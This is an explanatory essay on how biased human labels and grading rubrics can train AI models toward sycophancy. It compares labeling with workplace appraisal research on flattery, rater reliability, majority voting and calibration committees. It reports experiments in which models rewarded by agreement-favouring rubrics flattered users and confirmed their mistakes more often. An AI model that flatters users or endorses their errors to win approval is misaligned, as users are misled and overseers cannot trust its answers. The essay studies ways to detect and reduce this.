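| Score | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Says clearly that the belief is wrong and explains what is true | "Muscle can't turn into fat. They are different tissues, and unused muscle shrinks." |
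| 4 | Says that the belief is wrong without explaining why | "That's a common myth." |
| 3 | Gives correct facts but doesn't connect them to the error | "Unused muscle gets smaller over time." |
| 2 | Avoids the issue | "Bodies change in all sorts of ways when people stop training." |
| 1 | Confirms the error | "Yes, and that's why it's so important to keep training." |

Suppose a user remarks that muscle turns into fat. One reply calls the remark very perceptive, agrees with it and offers an encouraging exercise plan. Another just says "No" and explains in two sentences that muscle and fat are different tissues. The flattering reply gets a 1 and the blunt one gets a 5. A third reply that explained the mistake kindly would also get a 5, so rudeness doesn't raise the score.

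Suppose the form has only one item, "overall quality", so the labeler has to combine correctness, clarity and tone in her head. She might think the flattering reply deserves 1 for correctness, 4 for clarity and 5 for tone, and the blunt reply 5, 4 and 2. If she weights the three equally, the blunt reply wins by 3.67 to 3.33. If tone counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the flattering reply wins by 3.75 to 3.25. With the other two weighted equally, the flattering reply wins whenever tone counts for more than 40%.

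The developer sees only the final score and cannot tell which weights the rater used. She may not know either, since she may give tone more weight without intending to when a reply makes her feel good. With separate scales, the developer would see the 1 for correctness and could decide how much tone should count.

Separate scales work only if labelers score each one independently, and research on the halo effect suggests that raters often don't. According to the National Research Council, supervisors' scores on specific aspects of performance add relatively little information beyond their overall opinion of an employee. A labeler who likes the flattering reply might persuade herself that it only avoids the issue and give it a 2. She would find that harder than a supervisor would, because the sentence confirming the mistake is on her screen.

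The labeler also has to know that the user is wrong. If she believes that muscle turns into fat, she will see no error to correct, and an anchored scale does not contain the fact she is missing. She also should not use the scale when the user is right, because the model could then earn high scores for disputing true statements. Someone therefore needs to check the user's claim before anyone scores the reply.

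The AI grader in Meta's audit of preference data worked in this order. Its instructions also contained 27 worked examples of difficult cases, like the practice cases a trainer shows new raters. The grader agreed closely with experts, but one cannot tell from that agreement how much the examples contributed.

Human labelers might need more practice to reach a similar standard on personal questions, since even the experts in *What Users Cannot See* agreed only moderately about how much a reply endorsed the user. Practice cases should therefore include sympathetic replies that endorse a harmful plan and equally sympathetic replies that do not endorse it.

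### Rubrics that rewarded the wrong behaviour

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested what happens when the scoring instructions themselves favour agreement. They had an AI judge, instead of labelers, score replies against a rubric (a written list of what to reward and penalise). They then used the scores to train a small Llama model.

The researchers started with a list of 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI models and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, the AI model Claude Opus wrote two grading rubrics, one that emphasised the value and one that suppressed it by rewarding its opposite. The request for these rubrics did not mention sycophancy.

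Some criteria turned a reasonable value into an instruction to agree with the user. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under either rubric, the flattering reply about muscle would score higher than the blunt correction. The criteria are clear and specific, so a judge who followed them more carefully would reward the mistake more consistently.

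After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested every version of the model on the same set of about 3,300 messages, using a separate grader that was not given the rubrics.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (average of 20) | 36.93% |

Emphasising a value thus produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it. Emphasis produced more for all 20 values, which would be very unlikely if the rubrics made no difference. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap was still growing, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it.

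The effect is small for such a strong contrast. Even the rubrics that rewarded the opposite of supportiveness and similar values left the model agreeing inappropriately more than a third of the time, so most of its sycophancy had other causes. The researchers had also chosen the 20 values because they were likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, emphasising some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it. Emphasising a pleasant-sounding value does not by itself make a model sycophantic, and much seems to depend on how the rubric defines that value.

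The results show that criteria rewarding the wrong behaviour can make a model worse, which supports half of the idea that anchors help only if they describe the right behaviour. To test the other half, researchers would need to compare the original rubric with one that defined supportiveness as, for example, acknowledging the user's feelings while clearly correcting any mistake.

They would also need to try it with people, since the judge was an AI model and may have followed its instructions more literally than a labeler would. Labelers told to reward replies that avoid correcting factual errors might object or quietly ignore the rule. Even with a well-written rubric, they might favor agreeable replies because they like them, and this experiment did not measure how much the rubric would reduce that preference.

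## Trials of using several raters, or raters who are not the target

An employee may have charmed only her supervisor, so a company could ask several people to rate her, hoping the others will offset his generosity. It could also leave the rating to someone she had no reason to flatter. AI developers can likewise use several labelers, or labelers who did not take part in the conversation they are rating. But extra raters help only if their biases differ, and an outsider may not know enough about the work or the conversation to judge it well.

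### How much of a rating comes from the rater

In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, Viswesvaran and colleagues (1996) estimated the interrater reliability of supervisors' overall ratings at .52, the figure that Higgins and colleagues later used in their corrections. On the usual reading, 48% of the variation in one supervisor's scores is not shared with another's. Coworkers agreed with each other less than supervisors did. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves than with other raters, so a supervisor can apply a consistent standard that other raters don't share.

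A newer estimate of interrater reliability is higher, at .65. It comes from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which pooled 132 samples using a method that keeps the largest ones from dominating the result. Reliability was .57 for managers and .68 for other employees, so the paper advises against using one average for every job.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to separate the sources of disagreement in two sets of more than 2,000 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in one set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

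More recently, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues) analysed supervisors' ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 at other companies. Differences connected with the rater accounted for over 49% of the variation in both samples. In the manufacturing sample, the researchers could separate supervisors' general severity or generosity (17–22% of the variation) from their views of particular employees (26–34%). Flattery would mostly affect these views, because it makes a supervisor favour one person over another.

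But honest disagreement would appear there too. One supervisor may know an employee from client meetings and another from her work on deliveries, and she may be better at one than the other. This possibility is central to a long dispute over the .52. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2000 that differences between raters should count as error. Murphy and DeShon replied that treating all of them as error had no clear justification.

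Jackson and colleagues looked for a middle position using data from assessment centres, where candidates complete several work exercises in front of trained assessors. In two studies, 34–38% of the variation reflected assessors' ability to tell one exercise from another. If a similar share of the systematic differences between supervisors is real information, the reliability of overall scores rises from .50 to as much as .69 in the first sample, and from .49 to .66 in the second. They present this as a theoretical estimate. It may be too high, since assessment centres choose exercises that differ from one another, whereas two supervisors often see much the same work.

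The supervisors in both samples had practised on mock assessments, and those in the second had to pass a test before they could rate anyone. About half the variation still came from the rater. There was no untrained comparison group, so one can't tell whether the practice helped.

Labelers comparing the same two replies have less reason to disagree than workplace raters, because they all read the same text. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional reliability of about .80 for jobs in which two raters watch the same person at the same time. Disagreements between labelers more likely come from differences in taste, knowledge or care.

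### What averaging removes

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average becomes as raters are added. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Number of raters | Starting from .52 | Starting from .65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .65 |
| 3 | .76 | .85 |
| 5 | .84 | .90 |

As with labels, averaging supervisors' scores cancels their individual quirks but not a bias they share. If an employee has charmed three supervisors and each scores them 0.3 too high, the average is also 0.3 too high.

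If she has charmed only one of the three raters, averaging their scores reduces the extra 0.3 to 0.1. Using several raters therefore protects a company against an employee who flatters only her boss, but not against one who flatters every rater.

Higgins reports a correlation of .17 between ingratiation and a supervisor's rating. Suppose three supervisors rate each employee, and each supervisor's rating has a reliability of .52. If ingratiation affects only one of them, its correlation with the average rating falls to about .07. If it affects all three equally, the correlation rises to about .21, because averaging removes random differences that had partly hidden the effect.

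### What majority voting does to a shared bias

A developer who collects several labels for each pair of replies often keeps only the majority's choice. If each labeler independently picks the flattering reply with probability p, a majority of three picks it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The table compares a pair on which labelers slightly favour flattery with one on which most of them see through it.

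| Labelers voting | Each picks the flattering reply 55% of the time | Each picks it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 16.3% |

Voting strengthens whichever preference is more common, so it works well for removing occasional lapses but poorly for removing a bias that most labelers have. With 101 voters, a 55% preference for flattery would become a majority for flattery about 84% of the time.

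The small change from 55% to 59.3% nearly doubles the flattering reply's reward advantage under the Bradley–Terry formula, from 0.20 to 0.38. With the larger advantage, optimisation at a strength of 5 would raise the share of agreeing answers in the earlier example about muscle turning into fat from 30% to 74%, instead of to 54%.

These figures assume that labelers choose independently. At the other extreme, every labeler might be swayed by the flattery on the same 55% of pairs and reject it on the rest. A majority would then pick the flattering reply as often as a single labeler does, so adding labelers would not help.

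Labelers can develop a shared bias from their work as well as their backgrounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers may move between labeling harmful content and ranking replies for the same contractor, under the same incentives and monitoring. If the strain of one task affects their judgment in the other, it could bias many of them in the same direction.

### Employees who rate each other

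Adding raters can also create new reasons to rate generously. *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You* (Artz, Deller and Leonelli, 2025) studied a European online fashion retailer where about 5,000 office employees nominated colleagues to rate them. Supervisors could veto nominations or add other raters. Employees received about five ratings each, nearly half of them from colleagues they were also rating.

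Mutual ratings averaged 3.70 on a five-point scale, against 3.45 for one-sided ratings. The gap was still about 0.2 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, after adjusting for other differences, including each rater's usual generosity and each employee's average rating. That is larger than the 0.14 points that Higgins's figures imply for a strongly ingratiating employee.

The gap could also arise without any trading of favours, because people may nominate colleagues they have worked well with, and those colleagues may honestly think highly of them. Artz and colleagues used the vetoes to separate the two explanations. When a supervisor blocked one of the two ratings in a mutual pair, the remaining rater had the same reasons to like the employee but could no longer expect a rating in return that year. These ratings were higher than ordinary one-sided ratings, which suggests that liking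 or good experiences contributed. They were still lower than ratings from pairs who did rate each other, which suggests that reciprocity raised ratings further.

Other patterns fit an exchange of favours. The premium was larger for pairs who rated each other in both years of the study, and for pairs in which both employees were ready for promotion but not competing for the same post. It also grew with the score the employee gave in return. Employees who gave a colleague a 1 or 2 got no significant premium from that colleague. The company had no independent measure of performance, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the premium was inflation.

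Supervisors did little to correct for it. They were less likely to veto a mutual nomination than a one-sided one, perhaps because vetoes annoyed people. Employees who lost a mutual rater to a veto were more likely to refuse requests to rate others. When supervisors had fewer than five ratings for an employee, they gave more weight to the mutual ones. They may have believed that colleagues who rated each other knew each other's work better, and mutual ratings did come with longer comments. Artz and colleagues suggest showing supervisors which ratings are mutual so they can decide how much to trust them.

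Labelers cannot make this kind of bargain, since the model does not rate them. Feedback from ordinary users more closely resembles the way employees chose their raters. People who enjoy a flattering chatbot may keep using it and clicking thumbs-up, while those who dislike it leave. A developer who collected more clicks would then mostly be adding ratings from people the chatbot already pleases.

### Committees that review the scores

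Some companies have a calibration committee, a group of managers who review supervisors' ratings before they become final. At the company studied in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, the committees usually consisted of managers one level above the supervisors. According to SF Magazine's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process*, the managers first agreed on what performance each score required, then went through the ratings of everyone who shared a bonus pool.

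The committees changed 25% of the ratings. They lowered scores more often than they raised them, and by larger amounts, especially when the supervisor was more generous than average. Ratings became less lenient and more consistent between supervisors, but they bunched more closely around the middle of the scale. Bunching can hide the difference between an excellent employee and an ordinary one, so more consistent ratings aren't necessarily more accurate.

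A committee can correct a generous supervisor's ratings by comparing his average with other supervisors'. Favouritism is harder to detect, because a supervisor can give his favourite a 5 and still have a normal average. To notice it, the committee has to know something about the favourite's work. The committees in this study were less likely to change the ratings of employees far below them in the hierarchy, whose work the supervisor knew much better than they did. That deference makes sense if the supervisor is honest, but if an employee has charmed him, it leaves the employee's inflated score in place.

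Discussion can't fully solve this problem when the committee learns about the employee mainly from her supervisor. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, point to a conflict of incentives in the process. A supervisor who wants a high score for an employee can describe her successes in detail and leave out a missed deadline. The committee may then sincerely agree on a score based on a one-sided account.

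Review doesn't always reduce leniency either. Patterson (2023), in *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, found that having a committee made ratings of low performers more lenient. Guidance on how many people should get each score reduced leniency and weakened the committee's effect. At the online retailer, which gave supervisors such guidance, committees raised 2% of ratings and lowered 7%. The committees gave about equal weight to mutual and one-sided ratings.

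If a developer has labelers discuss their disagreements, each should record a choice before the discussion starts. Otherwise, one confident labeler who likes the flattering reply could persuade four others, and the developer would see five matching labels that reflect one person's opinion. Recording the first choices also lets the developer check whether discussion led labelers to choose the more accurate reply or only to agree with each other.

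### Keeping the evaluator's identity secret

An employee can aim her flattery only if she knows whose opinion counts. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised trial with 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces. Each had a two-year contract, hoped for a permanent post, and reported to two supervisors. For each employee, the researchers randomly chose one supervisor as the evaluator, whose score would count towards the permanent post. At the start of the year, they told two-thirds of the employees who their evaluator was, and the others learned only at the end.

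The researchers did not tell the supervisors which of them was the evaluator. When the employee knew, her evaluator still rated her 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on a seven-point scale than her other supervisor did. When she didn't know, there was no significant gap. The evaluator was chosen at random, so the gap must have come from what happened after employees learned who the evaluator was.

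de Janvry and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each supervisor's score depends on three things:

score = α × work that both supervisors value + work done for this supervisor + flattery of this supervisor.

Here α is the weight that supervisors give to the shared work. An employee who knows which supervisor will evaluate her benefits only from flattering that one. If each supervisor has a 50% chance of evaluating her, the expected benefit of flattering either one is half as large. Work that both value is worth as much as before, so she has a reason to do more of it.

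Employees seem to have shifted their effort. When the evaluator's identity was secret, their coworkers, whose opinions did not count, rated their performance 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their pay, which for some included bonuses for work such as extra shifts, was about 2% higher. For nurses, the difference was about 6%, equivalent to nearly six more night shifts a month. The other supervisor also gave higher scores, while the evaluator's scores hardly changed, presumably because he benefited from the better work but lost the special attention.

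The trial can't show how much of that attention was flattery, because employees who knew who would evaluate them also put more effort into the tasks that person assigned. De Janvry and colleagues regard their evidence on personal favours and flattery as only suggestive. About a quarter of the employees left the sample, often because they or a supervisor changed jobs, but keeping the evaluator's identity secret did not affect the dropout rate.

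By the same model, averaging both supervisors' scores would also halve the benefit of flattering either one, without secrecy. It would also give the company a more reliable rating. Secrecy is more useful when the company can collect only one score or wants to avoid an open disagreement between the supervisors.

Hiding the labeler's identity from a language model in training would achieve little, because the model does not plan whom to please. The effect of weighting raters does carry over from workplace appraisals, since a habit that appeals to only some labelers gets less reward when those labelers supply fewer of the labels.

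### Separating the person in the conversation from the rater

A more direct remedy is to have one person deal with the employee and another rate her. Evidence from job interviews suggests this could help, since ingratiation correlated less than half as strongly with observers' ratings as with targets' ratings. But an observer can also miss good work.

The design of *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* (Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate, 2016) shows both the promise and the drawbacks of this remedy. Sixty new medical graduates in the Netherlands and Germany spent a simulated day on a hospital ward with actors as patients. Three clinicians rated each graduate: one acted as the supervisor, another listened to all their conversations without taking part, and a third saw only the final report. The 25 clinicians rotated through these roles at random,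 so differences between the roles did not simply reflect which clinicians preferred which role.

Clinicians who saw only the report gave lower scores for teamwork (by 0.38 points on a five-point scale) and for communication with colleagues (by 0.48). The paper reports no such drop for clinicians who listened in. If charm had raised the supervisors' scores, the listeners would probably have been stricter too. A simpler explanation is that people who had not seen the graduates work with colleagues may have given them less credit for it.

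That evidence is weak because the researchers compared the roles on seven skills, the teamwork result was barely significant, and they did not measure ingratiation. But the rotation would work well for labeling. A developer could have the same people write some prompts and judge replies to other people's prompts, then compare how often they chose the flattering reply in each role. About 1,600 comparisons per role would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50%, which is few compared with the hundreds of thousands of pairs in some training sets.

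Third-party labelers would probably mark down obvious flattery, as the readers did in the studies by Rehani and colleagues, but they would still need to check the facts to catch unwarranted agreement. But a labeler told to choose as if she had written the prompt may start to react like a target.

Outside raters also lack information that only the user has. Suppose a user asks whether it was reasonable to leave her job without notice, but doesn't mention that her manager had been harassing her. A reply that supports her decision may look like flattery to a labeler, though the user knows it is sound. If a patient asks what a test result means, a labeler can check whether the explanation is correct, but only the patient knows whether she understood it. The 2025 study of third-party emotion labels found that even a user's mood is hard for outsiders to read.

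A developer could recover some of this by asking users to write down what they need in a sentence before they see any replies. The patient might write that she wants to know whether to call her doctor today. An outside labeler could then judge the replies against that purpose. Because she wrote it beforehand, flattery in the replies could not have influenced it. Users could still rate what they know best, such as whether an answer was clear, while outsiders judged whether it was right.

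### Hiding the user's opinion from labelers

A labeler who doesn't know what the user believes can't reward a reply for agreeing with the user. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure muscle turns into fat when you stop training. How fast does it happen?" The developer could show labelers a neutral version, such as "What happens to muscle when people stop training?", with the same two replies. The labelers would then have to choose between the replies on accuracy and clarity.

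The replies would need editing too, because one that begins "You're absolutely right" reveals what the user thinks. Removing such phrases also removes some of the flattery that the developer wants labelers to penalise. Blinded labels are therefore better used to judge a reply's substance, with its tone rated separately. Blinding also doesn't help when the labeler believes the myth herself.

Gaebler and colleagues tested a penalty that also relied on removing the user's opinion from the prompt. But it compared two of the model's own answers without human labelers, so its success doesn't show how people would label the edited prompts.

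Many requests can't be separated from the user's opinions. When a student asks for comments on her essay, the labeler has to read the essay, which is full of her opinions. At most, a developer can hide that she wrote it by presenting it as the work of an unnamed student. A user's account of a quarrel is similarly hard to make neutral. In other cases, the opinion is useful information. If an experienced mechanic says that a noise comes from the gearbox, a good reply should take that seriously, but a labeler who can't see the remark might prefer a reply that ignores it.

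### Mixed pools and recorded disagreements

Mixing different kinds of labelers helps when they have different biases. Suppose a quarter of labelers choose the flattering reply 70% of the time and the rest choose it 50% of the time. Together they choose it 55% of the time, as in the muscle example. If the developer recruits more widely and the susceptible group shrinks to a tenth, the figure falls to 52%. Optimisation at a strength of 5 would then raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 39%, rather than to 54%.

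Whether ordinary recruitment would achieve this depends on how much groups differ, which appraisal researchers also dispute. Scullen and colleagues found that a rater's position in the organisation had little effect compared with individual tendencies. If so, adding subordinates to a panel of bosses increases the number of raters but adds little difference in perspective. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010) disputes this finding. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may offer different but equally valid views of the same person.

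There is some evidence that groups of labelers differ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that people's beliefs and identities affect which messages they label as toxic, and that language datasets mostly reflect the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. A pool of labelers with a wider range of beliefs should be less likely to share any particular user's mistake. It would do less to counter a liking for praise, which people in every group may have. The preference for agreement was small in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. This is encouraging, but that dataset differed from the others in too many ways to attribute the result to the mix of annotators.

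A developer loses part of the benefit of a mixed pool by reducing its labels to a majority vote. Suppose four in five labelers believe that muscle turns into fat and choose the reply that agrees, while the fifth knows it doesn't and chooses the other reply. A majority of five labelers drawn from this pool would choose the agreeing reply 94% of the time. If the developer trains on all the individual choices instead, the reward model learns from an 80% preference. It still favours the agreeing reply, but by half as much (1.39 against 2.79).

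Models can also learn from individual labelers directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe jury learning, which keeps dissenting views instead of merging them into one label. They also describe work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved each annotator's perspective could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Neither approach establishes which labelers are right, so a developer who knows that they split four to one over a factual claim still has to look up the answer.

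Recorded disagreements can at least show which ratings to check. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) similarly sent experts the statements that AI models had labeled differently. But if every labeler enjoys the same compliment, they will all agree and nobody will send the pair to an expert. A developer can find some of these cases by comparing users' ratings with outsiders' ratings of the same reply. A reply that users like much more than outsiders do may have flattered the users, or it may have met a need that the outsiders couldn't see, so an expert would have to read the conversation to tell which.
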